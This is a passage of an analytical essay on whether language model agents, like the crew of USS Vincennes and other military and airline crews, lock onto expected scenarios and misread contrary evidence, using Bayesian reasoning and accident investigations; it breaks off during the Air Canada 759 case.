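# Do language model agents lock onto expected scenarios and misread contrary evidence?

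## The claim that machines would avoid a human error

In scenario fulfillment, a person distorts or discounts incoming data so that it fits a situation they already expect. US Navy investigators used the phrase in 1988 to explain part of why the crew of USS Vincennes, a cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Some writers on military robotics have since listed it among the human errors that a well-designed machine could avoid. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now run as agents that read data, use software tools and take actions over many steps, often with nobody checking each one. Experiments are needed to show whether these agents avoid the error. The original claim was about a different kind of machine and was more modest than summaries can make it sound.

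In *Counterpoint*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin (2015) argued against a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons and listed six reasons why future robots "may be able to outperform humans from an ethical perspective" in battle. One is that robots need not protect themselves, so they can hold fire when a target is uncertain. He gives scenario fulfillment one sentence, saying that avoiding it "is possible" and that it was a factor in the Vincennes shootdown. He doesn't explain how designers would achieve this. Arkin wanted such robots only for narrow missions such as clearing rooms or guarding a perimeter, alongside soldiers, and he supported a moratorium in the meantime. He was not writing about language models, and the agents that companies now build on them did not yet exist.

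The argument was already several years old. In February 2008, the lemonodor blog post *Ethics in Lethal Robots* discussed a long paper in which Arkin proposed a control system to keep a robot's lethal actions within the laws of war. His book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* followed in 2009. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, an article that draws mainly on the book, Arkin wrote that robots "need not be vulnerable" to the pattern. In his chapter for a volume from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA (2017), he wrote instead that developers can build robots that are not vulnerable to it. The chapter also defines the pattern more fully than the 2015 article does. Under stress, Arkin writes, people distort or neglect contradictory information and use new information in ways that fit what they already believe. He calls this "a form of premature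 cognitive closure".

In all three texts, Arkin cites "Rules of Engagement", by the political scientist Scott Sagan, for the Vincennes example. It came out in 1991 in the journal *Security Studies* and also, according to Sagan (2026), *Curriculum Vitae*, as a chapter in Alexander George's collection *Avoiding War*. The phrase "scenario fulfillment" is older. Rochlin (1990), in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, quotes it from the Navy's investigation, where investigators wrote that one officer "appears to have distorted data flow" without being aware of it. So the phrase entered the debate as a tentative description of one person's conduct, without a test that could be run on a robot.

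Arkin had in mind a machine that a human has programmed in advance. In the UNODA chapter he says that autonomy, to a roboticist, means handing decisions to such a machine. His prototype, the "ethical governor", checks a proposed attack against prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and also requires a positive order from a human commander. Weapons already in service also follow explicit rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) describes the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot air defence systems as deterministic if-then code, whose behaviour engineers can in principle specify completely.

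The argument has some force for a machine of that kind. A rule that forbids firing on any aircraft sending a civilian identification code, for example, gives the same answer at the end of a gunfight as at the start, because it does not depend on what came before. The Vincennes case offers slight support for this, since by Rochlin's account data from the ship's electronics contradicted crew members' repeated reports that the airliner was descending.

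But Sharkey (2012), who wanted a ban, pointed out in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* that the ethical governor has no sensors of its own and depends entirely on information from other systems that engineers had yet to develop. If one of those systems has labelled an airliner a fighter, the machine will fire on the wrong target even if its rules about fighters are flawless. The part of the machine that interprets data would have to be free of scenario fulfillment, and Arkin's passage gives no reason to think it would be by default.

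Sharkey also revived computer scientist Drew McDermott's warning about "wishful mnemonics", names like UNDERSTAND that programmers give to code to describe what they hope it does. "Belief" and "expectation" carry the same risk when applied to a language model. To be usable, "belief" should mean something a researcher can record, such as the probability a model gives for a hypothesis or the answer it selects.

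Arkin's case depends as much on the weaknesses of soldiers as on the promise of robots. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller took up those weaknesses in 2023 in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a person who perceives accurately, reasons well, keeps fear and anger from affecting judgment and then acts as intended, and that nobody fights that way. In one study that Heller cites, trained officers judged the threat from incoming aircraft in six 18-minute simulated scenarios. The order in which evidence arrived strongly affected their judgments, they recalled more of the information that supported their final conclusions, and experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. Heller doesn't expect better training to help much, because teaching people that biases exist has no consistent effect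 and slower, more analytical methods need time that combat rarely allows.

This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a human in charge will read the evidence correctly, but it gives less support to the claim that a machine will. Studies of officers' errors cannot show that a machine reading the same screen would do better. For that, Heller relies partly on expected progress in sensors and AI. Heller also describes weapons as simply executing the targeting rules people have programmed into them, a description that fits language models poorly.

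### How a language model agent works

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next in a text. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training, first on enormous quantities of text and then on examples of good answers and completed tasks. No engineer has written a rule for how much a new log file should count against an earlier guess, so that also depends on training.

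An agent is a language model run in a loop. Suppose a company uses one to find out why payments on its website are failing. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, gives the model the request and a list of available tools. The model produces reasoning ("the database is probably overloaded") and a call to a tool that reads the database's log. The scaffold fetches the log, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or takes an action, such as restarting a server. The trace is the written record of the reasoning, tool calls and results.

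The text that the model takes in at each step is its context. By the tenth step the context holds the request, nine rounds of reasoning and nine tool results, and the remark about the database is still among them. Each new word depends on all of it:

P(next word | request, first guess, first result, second guess, second result, …)

An early diagnosis stays in the agent's context, so it can influence every later step. A model trained on human documents may well continue in line with that diagnosis, because documents are mostly consistent with themselves. But the log that contradicts the diagnosis is in the same context, word for word, and the model has no fear or fatigue to distract it. The agent's design does not settle whether the diagnosis or the log will have more influence.

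Long tasks can exceed the maximum length of a context, so many scaffolds delete old material or replace it with a summary. If the summary keeps the conclusion "database overloaded" but drops the log behind it, the agent can't check that conclusion in later steps. The scaffold partly causes this problem, so a better model might not fix it.

### Four biases that look alike from outside

If the agent wrongly blames the database, at least four different things may have gone wrong.

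Anchoring occurs when the first value or idea encountered influences a later judgment, even if it is irrelevant. Heller describes an experiment in which operators of the Patriot system watched aircraft appear one at a time and decided whether to attack. Some of the information about an aircraft was misleading, and the researchers varied when it appeared. The earlier it appeared, the more likely the operators were to rely on it. A customer's offhand mention of the database at the start of the request could anchor an agent similarly.

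An agent commits prematurely when it settles on one interpretation so early that it shuts out useful revision. For example, it might see a single slow query, restart the database and never open the payment logs. Arkin's phrase about cognitive closure comes closest to describing this, although his definition also covers distorting the evidence that does arrive.

Confirmation bias means seeking or favouring evidence that fits the current belief. The agent might search only the database's logs, or treat an ambiguous line in them as support. Heller gives a human example, the American attack in 2015 on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan. The military had assumed that the building was a Taliban base and took its arches as confirmation because a nearby Taliban base had similar ones, though arches are common in the region.

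In belief persistence, the agent holds a belief more firmly than the evidence now warrants, even if its search was fair. For example, it opens the payment log, finds that a security certificate expired at the moment the failures began, and goes on blaming the database as confidently as before.

Distinguishing these faults matters in practice because they need different remedies. An instruction to read every log before acting could fix premature commitment without affecting belief persistence. One fault can also occur without another. For example, an agent can start from a badly anchored estimate and then revise it by exactly the right amount. It is rarely possible to tell from the wrong answer alone which fault produced it.

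### When keeping a belief is correct

To say that someone holds a belief too firmly, one needs a standard for how firmly to hold it. Bayes' rule supplies one. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before a piece of evidence is taken into account, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under that hypothesis than under its rival. With two hypotheses that cover all the possibilities, the rule is simplest in odds, the probability of one divided by the probability of the other:

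posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the agent gives 80% to a database fault and 20% to a fault in the payment system, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the database. It then reads a log entry that is eight times more likely if the payment system is at fault, which makes the likelihood ratio for the database 1/8. Multiplying 4 by 1/8 gives odds of 1 to 2, or a probability of about 33% that the database is at fault, so the agent should now favour the payment system.

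If the agent instead starts at 99%, the odds are 99 to 1, and the same log entry lowers them to about 12.4 to 1, a probability of roughly 93%. It should still blame the database. Both agents have responded correctly to the same evidence, though someone who saw only their final diagnoses might call the first open-minded and the second stubborn. Keeping a belief is therefore not in itself a bias, but failing to revise it as such evidence accumulates would be. A second independent entry of equal strength should lower the 99% belief to about 61%, and a third to about 16%.

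An agent can update correctly on the evidence and still be wrong because its starting belief was unjustified. The 99% may be sound if it came from a long record of similar failures, but if it came from the first line of a customer's complaint, the agent made its error before it saw any logs. The military made a different mistake with the hospital's arches. Ordinary buildings in the region had arches too, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1, and seeing them should have barely changed the military's belief.

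Researchers can seldom put an exact likelihood ratio on a real log file or radar track, but they can still check whether the order of the evidence changes an agent's conclusion. Multiplying likelihood ratios gives the same product in any order, so two agents that receive the same facts in different orders should finish with the same posterior, unless the order itself carries information. The Patriot experiment revealed an error this way without anyone calculating the correct probability.

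Actions also need a standard, because the right action depends on the harm a mistake would do as well as on probabilities. If wrongly restarting the database would do nine times the harm of wrongly leaving it alone, the agent should restart it only when the probability that it needs restarting is above 90%. The agent that is still at 93% after reading the contrary log entry should therefore go ahead. The agent that started at 80% would not have been justified in restarting the database even before it read the log.

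### What would count as locking on

An agent has locked on when it forms an expectation early, then receives evidence against it, and fails to adjust its reading of the situation or its actions as it should. The evidence must have reached the model. If a tool crashed or a summary dropped the crucial line, the agent was uninformed, and if it never looked, its search was at fault. The expectation must also have come before the evidence. A trace of the agent's steps can help establish that order, which the final answer doesn't show.

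To avoid the error, an agent must change its belief by about as much as the evidence warrants. An agent that falls from 80% to 75% confidence on evidence that warranted a fall to 33% has locked on, even though its belief moved in the right direction. One that falls from 99% to 93% on the same evidence has not, because that is the fall the evidence warrants from a higher starting point. An agent that drops a well-founded belief at the first odd reading makes the opposite mistake, and a test that counts every change of mind as a success would miss it. Belief and action can also fail separately. For example, an agent may write in its trace that the certificate has expired and then restart the database anyway.

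## Combat investigations: USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg

The Vincennes shootdown is a natural test case for the definition of locking on. The fullest record is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team questioned the crew and had the data tapes from Aegis, the system that links the cruiser's radar, computers and weapons. Engineers used the tapes to reconstruct the airliner's flight second by second and to determine which buttons many of the operators pressed.

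### What the crew expected

By July 1988 the crew of the Vincennes had good reasons to expect an attack from the air. Iran and Iraq had been attacking ships in the Persian Gulf for four years. In April, during a day of fighting with American forces, Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft share. In late June Iran moved at least one F-14 fighter there. Commanders warned the Vincennes about the F-14s on 26 June and, on 2 July, about likely Iranian retaliation. Intelligence reports also pointed to an unusual attack over the 4 July weekend. Standing orders required American ships to label every aircraft coming out of Iran "unknown assumed enemy". After the shootdown, General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, ordered a correction to that guidance.

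The Vincennes crew also knew what could happen to a crew that did not expect an attack. On the evening of 17 May 1987, the frigate USS Stark was on escort patrol in the Gulf. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) recounts that an American radar aircraft alerted the Stark's crew to an Iraqi jet. The Iraqi pilot attacked the ship by mistake and killed 37 sailors, who had not fired a shot. American commanders then received revised rules of engagement. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, summed them up by saying that commanders "do not have to be shot at before responding". Fogarty listed the Stark attack among the reasons for the Vincennes captain's decision to fire. A crew that responds to such an attack by firing on weaker evidence lowers the risk of another one, but it will also fire on more harmless aircraft.

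### Seven minutes on 3 July

At 6:43 a.m. Greenwich time, the Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on Iranian gunboats. They were still fighting at 6:47, when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The cruiser's radar detected it immediately, 47 nautical miles away. The sailor supervising aircraft identification checked a timetable of commercial flights at his console. Several people in the combat information center, the room from which the crew fights the ship, heard a voice on an internal circuit report an F-14. They thought the report came from the ship's signals intelligence staff, who denied making it.

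Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III codes, while Mode II codes are for military aircraft. The airliner sent the same Mode III code, 6760, from takeoff until the missiles hit. At about 6:50, the identification supervisor saw a Mode II code, 1100, on a separate readout. The crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code, and he announced a possible F-14.

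Fogarty's explanation is that the supervisor selected the airliner's track as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The selection moved with the airliner, but the query stayed on the area around Bandar Abbas because an operator had to move it by hand. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code, and atmospheric conditions that day could have carried it unusually far.

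The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III response. This was weak evidence against an F-14, because Iranian military aircraft also sometimes used Mode III and sometimes flew along commercial routes.

At 6:51 Captain Will Rogers's main air-defence adviser told the regional commander by radio that the ship would fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away. Within the same minute an officer told Rogers "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged it. When the aircraft reached 20 miles, Rogers held fire. The crew kept broadcasting warnings, but nobody answered.

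At roughly 15 miles, by Fogarty's reckoning, the information coordinator began to report that the aircraft was losing height. According to the tapes, it climbed throughout. The altitudes that crew members later gave investigators were wrong in both directions:

| Crew member | Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Altitude recalled (feet) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator broadcasting warnings | 25 | 12,000 | 8,400 |
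| Operator broadcasting warnings | 10 | 7,800 | 12,950 |
| Air controller | 15 | 7,700 | 11,000 |
| Information coordinator | 15 | 11,000 | 11,400 |
| Information coordinator | 10 | 10,000 | 12,950 |

The first operator remembered a climb of about 4,500 feet as a descent of about 4,200 feet. He told investigators about the 7,800-foot figure, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind."

Rogers turned the firing key at 6:54:05. Two missiles struck the airliner 38 seconds later at 13,500 feet, inside its assigned corridor. When he decided to fire, Rogers had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and had heard reports of a descent for only the last 20 or 30 seconds of that time.

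### The investigators' explanation

Fogarty could not reconcile the tapes with the testimony, so he asked a Navy medical team for advice. Drawing on their conclusions, he wrote that "stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role". He thought the information coordinator, convinced by the Mode II report, had unconsciously tried to "make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". Crist endorsed this explanation and added that under such conditions "the mind may reject incongruent data". But Crowe wrote in his endorsement that the altitude error was the most puzzling mistake of the day and that the investigation had not explained it.

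Even if Fogarty's reading for the Navy is right, scenario fulfillment describes only one person's part in the disaster, the information coordinator's. He expected an F-14 from about 6:50 and reported that the aircraft was descending when the correct altitude on his console showed it climbing. The definition fits the others less well. Rogers was following the gunboats on his display and relied on what people told him about aircraft. By Fogarty's reckoning, they gave him the right altitude until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, then told him it was descending, so he no longer received the evidence that it was still climbing. His air-defence adviser had that evidence on a console directly in front of him but did not look, which is a failure of search.

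There is also little evidence for that part. Roberts (1992) points out in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* that the ship recorded its radio circuits but not its internal voice circuits, so accounts of what anyone said about altitude before the launch, and when, rely on memory. Some of those memories probably formed after the launch. Fogarty's team traced one supervisor's figure of 7,800 feet to the wreckage, which fell through that height 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

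Fogarty also suggested, more simply, that the coordinator may have called out only the aircraft's distance, which listeners took for its altitude, or may have confused the two numbers on his display. The distance was in fact falling. Anyone could make such a mistake in a noisy room without expecting an attack.

It isn't clear that a correct altitude report would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the false report may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. The aircraft had in fact come from an airfield that Iranian fighters used, was heading for the ship and was ignoring warnings.

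### Rival accounts

Rogers never accepted that his crew had misread their screens. Roberts quotes a passage from Rogers's memoir in which he asks the medical team how five people at five consoles could all have seen something that the data did not support. The team replied that such a shared misperception was "highly implausible". In his endorsement, however, Crowe doubted that the others had reached their conclusion independently. The coordinator had been reporting range and altitude on a shared circuit at every opportunity, so one person's mistake might have led several others to report the same thing.

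Rogers believed instead that crew members had been looking at another aircraft's data. The Vincennes had first given the airliner the track number 4474, but its computers then adopted 4131, the number another American ship, USS Sides, had assigned. At 6:51 a British warship used 4474 on the shared data link for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. On this account, people who called up 4474 would have seen data for that aircraft, an American carrier plane that was descending. Dotterway interviewed Rogers, compared the crew's recollections with the tapes statistically, and agreed with him.

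Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up of tracks, but his team established only that no two aircraft shared the number 4131. An operator could still have called up 4474, and according to the U.S. Department of Defense timeline, one did so for five seconds. The aircraft with that number was flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported 445 knots for the airliner, which was actually flying at about 385, so they may have read the wrong aircraft's speed. But the other aircraft was at 11,900 feet and 110 miles away, and the system dropped its number before the first report of a descent, by Fogarty's timing. The theory could explain some of the remembered speeds, but it doesn't explain well why the coordinator kept reporting a falling altitude.

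The gunfight could explain why nobody caught the error, since overloaded people can fail to check a report even when they don't believe it very strongly. One of the ship's two main guns jammed at 6:50. To keep the other pointed at the boats, the ship turned hard at 30 knots, throwing books and loose equipment to the floor.

The crew of the Sides, about 18 miles away, had the same general warnings about Iran and watched the same aircraft climb. One sailor took it for the regular airliner, and one officer judged it no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. This is evidence against expectation alone having caused the error. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the Sides was not in the gunfight and the aircraft was not flying straight at it.

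Another explanation blames the ship's command. In 1992 the journalist John Barry and the retired Marine officer Roger Charles described an overeager captain and panicked sailors, and quoted Navy men who called the ship a "Robo-cruiser" looking for trouble (summarised in Roberts). Fogarty's findings confirm that the Vincennes entered Iranian waters during the gunfight. The captain's aggression might explain why the ship was there, but it fits less well with Rogers's decision to let the aircraft come well inside the 20-mile line before he fired. Barry and Charles still used scenario fulfillment to explain the reports that the aircraft was descending.

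Roberts cites disagreements like these to argue that combat decisions are inherently hard to reconstruct. Governments want answers quickly, and early answers are often wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's first public statement with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said that the aircraft was flying at more than 500 miles an hour, diving and outside its normal corridor, and he was wrong on each point. Investigators also tend to arrange events on a timeline, which makes it easy to assume that earlier events caused later ones.

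People can also come to treat a guess as fact. Fogarty had written only that stress "may have" mattered. In October 1988 five psychologists who had read his report told Congress that predictable failures of judgment under stress had clearly contributed to the shootdown. Congress then funded a research program on tactical decisions under stress, which later contributed to naval training. Studies from the program cited the Vincennes to show the subject's importance. None of this added evidence about what had happened in the ship's combat information center.

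### Did the crew reject a correct machine?

Fogarty judged that Aegis had performed excellently, and wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. This version of the case, in which people overrode a machine that was right, best fits Arkin's claim about robots. But when the findings leaked, Time reported that some in Washington suspected the Navy of blaming its sailors to protect Aegis, which its carrier groups depended on.

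The investigation's evidence of poor design is a better reason to fault the system than suspicion about the Navy's motives. The four large screens that Rogers and his advisers watched could not show altitude as it changed. They had to find it on a small readout among about a dozen items, including course, speed, bearing and distance. Crowe suggested that the large screens might show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, which would have spared operators from comparing successive numbers during a gunfight. Fogarty recommended that the Navy find a way to make the transponder query follow whichever aircraft an operator had selected.

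The evidence favours bad presentation as the explanation for the transponder code error. The readout showed what was probably a genuine signal from a different aircraft, and the operator attributed it to the aircraft he had selected. The ship's main computer correctly held only the airliner's own code. An automated system receiving data from both the readout and the computer would have had to work out which to trust.

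The altitude error is harder to blame on the display. The coordinator's console showed the correct altitude. A cluttered readout makes a single misreading more likely, but it doesn't easily explain repeated reports of a descent when the displayed altitude only rose. Expectation could explain them, but so could faulty memory or confusion with the aircraft's distance, which was falling. The tapes are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

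### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In December 2024 the crew of another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired on two American jets. The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. On 21 December the group launched its first strikes on the Houthis, the Yemeni rebels who had been attacking ships there. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected.

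That night, as F/A-18s returned to the carrier, the crew mistook two of them for cruise missiles. The Navy released its 152-page investigation a year later, with many of the conclusions redacted. Marine Corps Times, citing the investigation, reports that the Gettysburg fired two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time, when it was already 22 December locally. The two people in the first jet ejected before the missile destroyed it. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The ship's crew had targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

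The investigators blamed expectation, though of a different kind from the one on the Vincennes. They wrote of "expectation and false belief" that two systems were working properly: the one that queries transponders and Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions. People on the cruiser also believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and labelled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly".

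People who wrongly believe an instrument works can misjudge what its readings show. When the identification system works, a contact that gives no friendly reply is much more likely to be an enemy missile than an American jet. But friendly jets also appear silent when the system is broken, so the likelihood ratio falls towards 1 and the silence is hardly evidence of a missile. A crew that didn't know about the fault could therefore have reasoned well and still fired on a friendly jet.

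It is uncertain how much the people on watch knew about the identification system's faults. In TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, Howard Altman reports that they were unaware the system was not working. Yet several sailors told investigators that it failed often. Someone who had seen weeks of faults and still trusted the system comes closer to locking onto an expected scenario than someone who simply had not heard about that night's failure.

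The delay after the launch may be the better example of a crew holding to a false belief against direct evidence. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or went unheard. The delay is an example only if the crew heard the calls and ignored them.

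Much of the rest of the investigation concerns equipment. Link 16 had failed for about three hours that evening. The identification system displayed old data and failed to match replies to the right tracks, and Navy officials later found that the problem extended well beyond the Gettysburg. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing the missiles. The radar aircraft overhead also had radar problems. The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

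The investigators also blamed training and coordination. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and its crew took no part in planning that day's attack. The air-defence briefing did not reach every unit. In the public summary that Janes quotes, the Navy attributed the misidentification to too little integrated training and a lack of both "forceful backup" on the cruiser and cohesion across the group. The quoted summary doesn't mention expectation or faulty equipment.

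The losses of the American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 and the F-16 on 4 December 2026 are not yet evidence of expectancy error, because no findings have been published on what the people involved expected and what their instruments showed. A mistaken expectation can cause the loss of a friendly aircraft, but so can a broken transponder, a missed message or a mechanical failure.

### The cases nobody investigates

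Investigators already know that the aircraft was harmless, so the airliner's steady climb stands out to them. The crew had to find it among everything else on their screens. The verdict also depends on the standard investigators choose. Fogarty judged Rogers's decision by what Rogers had been told and called it prudent. The Gettysburg investigators judged the ship's captain's decision "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him, and the Navy removed him from command. Neither verdict shows whether expectation distorted anyone's reading of the data.

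Accident reports are also a selected sample. The Navy investigated the Vincennes and the Gettysburg because their crews fired on harmless aircraft, and the Stark because its crew did not fire on a dangerous one. There is usually no disaster to investigate when a crew expects an attack and is right, or notices in time that the aircraft is harmless. By the time of the Gettysburg incident, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times in a little over a year, and expecting a missile must often have helped crews react in time.

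Unusually, the Vincennes investigation includes data on routine encounters. From 2 June to 2 July 1988, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. An operator who assumed that any challenged aircraft was Iranian and military would have been right 83% of the time, but would apparently have been wrong every time to assume that it was about to attack a ship. The last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping had been in February.

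Nobody recorded how often operators who were expecting a fighter read an airliner's altitude correctly. Without that number and the matching one for operators who expected nothing in particular, we can't tell whether the expectation caused more errors, or how many more.

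## Aviation accidents and field studies of experts

Investigators usually have better records of airline crashes than of combat errors. Large US airliners carry cockpit voice recorders, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, keeps public files on its major cases. Unlike investigators of a single event such as the Vincennes shootdown, NTSB staff can count errors across many accidents using one set of definitions.

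### Carrying on with the plan

NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 1978 to 1990, when US airlines flying larger aircraft had 293 accidents. The board carried out major investigations of 75 and held the crew at least partly responsible in 37. Its staff counted 302 errors in those 37 accidents and classed 51 as tactical decision errors, such as ignoring a warning or failing to change course of action after a signal to do so. Crews made such errors in 25 of the 37 accidents. The most common tactical decision error, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the aviation regulator, was failing to break off an unstabilized approach, in which the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise outside the limits for a safe landing.

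Judith Orasanu, a NASA psychologist, reexamined these errors with several colleagues. In *Risk Perception* (2002), Orasanu, Fischer and Davison report that about three-quarters of the tactical decision errors were plan continuation errors, in which a crew keeps to its original plan despite cues that conditions have changed. That would be about 38 of the 302 errors, or one in eight. Most occurred during approach and landing. Orasanu and colleagues also cite two samples from smaller operators, and *Pressing the Approach* (2006), a Flight Safety Foundation article by NASA researchers Benjamin Berman and Key Dismukes, gives two more figures.

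| Sample | Share involving plan continuation |
|---|---|
| 51 tactical decision errors in 37 major US airline accidents | about 75% of errors |
| Bad-weather accidents to private, charter and commuter flights | 62% of accidents |
| Incident reports about weather decisions from pilots of such flights | 35% of reports |
| 19 airline accidents in a NASA study | at least 9 accidents (47%) |
| Accidents and incidents that a Flight Safety Foundation task force reviewed | 42% of cases |

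These percentages don't measure how often crews wrongly continue when conditions change. Orasanu and Martin (1998) say in a note to *Errors in Aviation Decision Making* that they cannot know how often pilots continue in very similar conditions without harm. MIT data on flights near thunderstorms avoid part of this problem, because the researchers did not choose flights because they had crashed. Orasanu and colleagues report that the nearer pilots were to the airport, the more likely they were to fly through a storm rather than around it. Growing attachment to the plan could explain this, but so could having less room to manoeuvre.

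A plan continuation error need not involve a false belief. Orasanu and Martin distinguish crews that misread the situation from crews that read it correctly and then choose the wrong action. A captain who knows that a storm has reached the airport, and lands anyway to avoid a delay, has taken a bad risk but hasn't misread the data. Orasanu and Martin suggest four causes of such errors: ambiguous cues, underestimating the risk, goals that conflict with safety, and not thinking through the consequences. Only the first bears directly on how a crew reads the data. The NTSB's figures can't be used to count the crews that misread the situation, because the board deliberately left out errors of perception, memory and reasoning. Its reason was that such an error "rarely leaves a trace in the wreckage".

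Both kinds of failure, missing the evidence and understanding it without acting, can occur in one cockpit. In March 2000 a Southwest Airlines captain approached Burbank, California, far above the normal descent path. At 1,000 feet above the runway the aircraft was more than 50 knots too fast and descending at over three times the desired rate. An automatic voice repeated "sink rate" and "pull up". The captain landed, ran off the end of the runway and crossed a street. He later told investigators he had no idea the speed was so high. The first officer had seen that the approach was outside the limits, but said nothing because he could see the captain was already doing all he could to correct it.

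Workload is a serious alternative to expectation as an explanation. The captain was flying the aircraft in more than 80% of the 37 accidents, compared with about half of ordinary flights. The NTSB cites a NASA simulator experiment in which captains took longer to decide to shut down a failing engine when they were also flying. Captains who are flying have less attention to spare, and they must abandon what they are doing to change the plan. The experiment compared captains in two roles, flying and not flying, so it doesn't show how much expectation contributes.

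### Comair 5191: the wrong runway

Before dawn on 27 August 2006, a Comair regional jet crashed while taking off from Lexington, Kentucky, killing 49 of the 50 people aboard. The controller had told the crew to use runway 22. They turned onto runway 26, which at 3,501 feet was too short for their aircraft. The pilots had several cues that they were in the wrong place:

- The controller directed them to runway 22, and they repeated his instructions. They also taxied past signs that showed where they were, according to AviationPros' *Pilots Missed Many Signs in Comair Crash* (2007).
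- They had set a heading marker on their instruments to 227 degrees, almost exactly the direction of runway 22, a detail in AIN's *NTSB releases details Comair crash* (2007). Once they had lined up, the aircraft was pointing to about 266 degrees, a figure from FAA's *Bombardier CL-600-2B19*.
- The runway was dark. As the takeoff began, the first officer remarked that it was "weird with no lights", and the captain answered "Yeah".

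*Findings* (2022), published by the Federal Aviation Administration, lists the NTSB's 28 conclusions. The NTSB concluded that both pilots believed they were on runway 22 and realised that something was wrong only when it was too late to stop, although adequate cues had been available. The board explained that the pilots missed these cues after chatting about unrelated matters while taxiing, against the rules, which probably contributed to their losing track of where they were. The captain had also cut short the briefing on the taxi route. Neither pilot cross-checked the aircraft's position before takeoff, and confirmation bias "likely" influenced them. Their airport chart labelled the taxiways wrongly because of construction work, but the board ruled that out as a factor. It could not determine whether fatigue had contributed.

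NTSB's *Attempted Takeoff From Wrong Runway Comair Flight 5191* includes confirmation bias in one hedged finding but not in the statement of probable cause, where the board blamed the crew's failure to use the available cues and to verify the runway. The signs and the heading are weak evidence on whether confirmation bias played a part, because the pilots may never have looked at them. In that case the fault lay in their search, and distraction is enough to explain it.

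The remark about the lights is better evidence, because it shows that contrary information had reached both pilots. How much it should have changed their minds depends on how often runway 22 was dark at that hour. If pilots often saw its lights out for repairs, the darkness was only weak evidence that they were somewhere else. But comparing the heading with the runway number takes a glance, and taking off from the wrong runway can kill everyone aboard, so even a small doubt was reason to check. AIN's *Crew confusion contributed Kentucky takeoff accident* (2007) reports that during the investigation the NTSB's chairman asked two fellow board members, both former airline pilots, whether they had ever taken off into "a black hole". Both said no, but they already knew how this takeoff had ended.

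The only controller on duty also expected no trouble with the jet's taxi and was attending mainly to his radar, so he did not notice that it had stopped short of the wrong runway. He then turned to administrative work and missed the takeoff. Like the air-defence adviser on the Vincennes, he never took in the evidence, so his expectation affected where he looked rather than how he interpreted what he saw.

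### Air Canada 759: a taxiway taken for a runway

Shortly before midnight on 7 July 2017, an Air Canada A320 from Toronto was approaching San Francisco, cleared to land on runway 28R. For the last three nautical miles, the pilots were instead lined up with the parallel taxiway C, where four airliners were waiting to take off. The A320 passed over two of them and came down to 59 feet before it began to climb, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Flight missed taxiway touchdown by 59 feet* (2017). The captain had more than 20,000 hours of flying experience and the first officer about 10,000.

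The crew's error began with a missing fact. The airport had closed the neighbouring runway, 28L, and its lights were off. The pilots took the lit runway for 28L, as KQED's *NTSB Faults Air Canada Pilots for Last Year's Near Disaster at SFO* reports, and aimed at the next lit strip to its right. If both runways had been open, the pilots would also have seen a lit runway with a lit strip to its right, so at first glance the view fitted their belief well. The cues against it were these:

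- A notice of the closure, marked "NEW", was in the crew's flight papers, but among ten pages of notices. Neither pilot remembered reading it, according to Max Trescott's *NTSB Report on Air Canada 759 Taxiway Incident at SFO* (2018).
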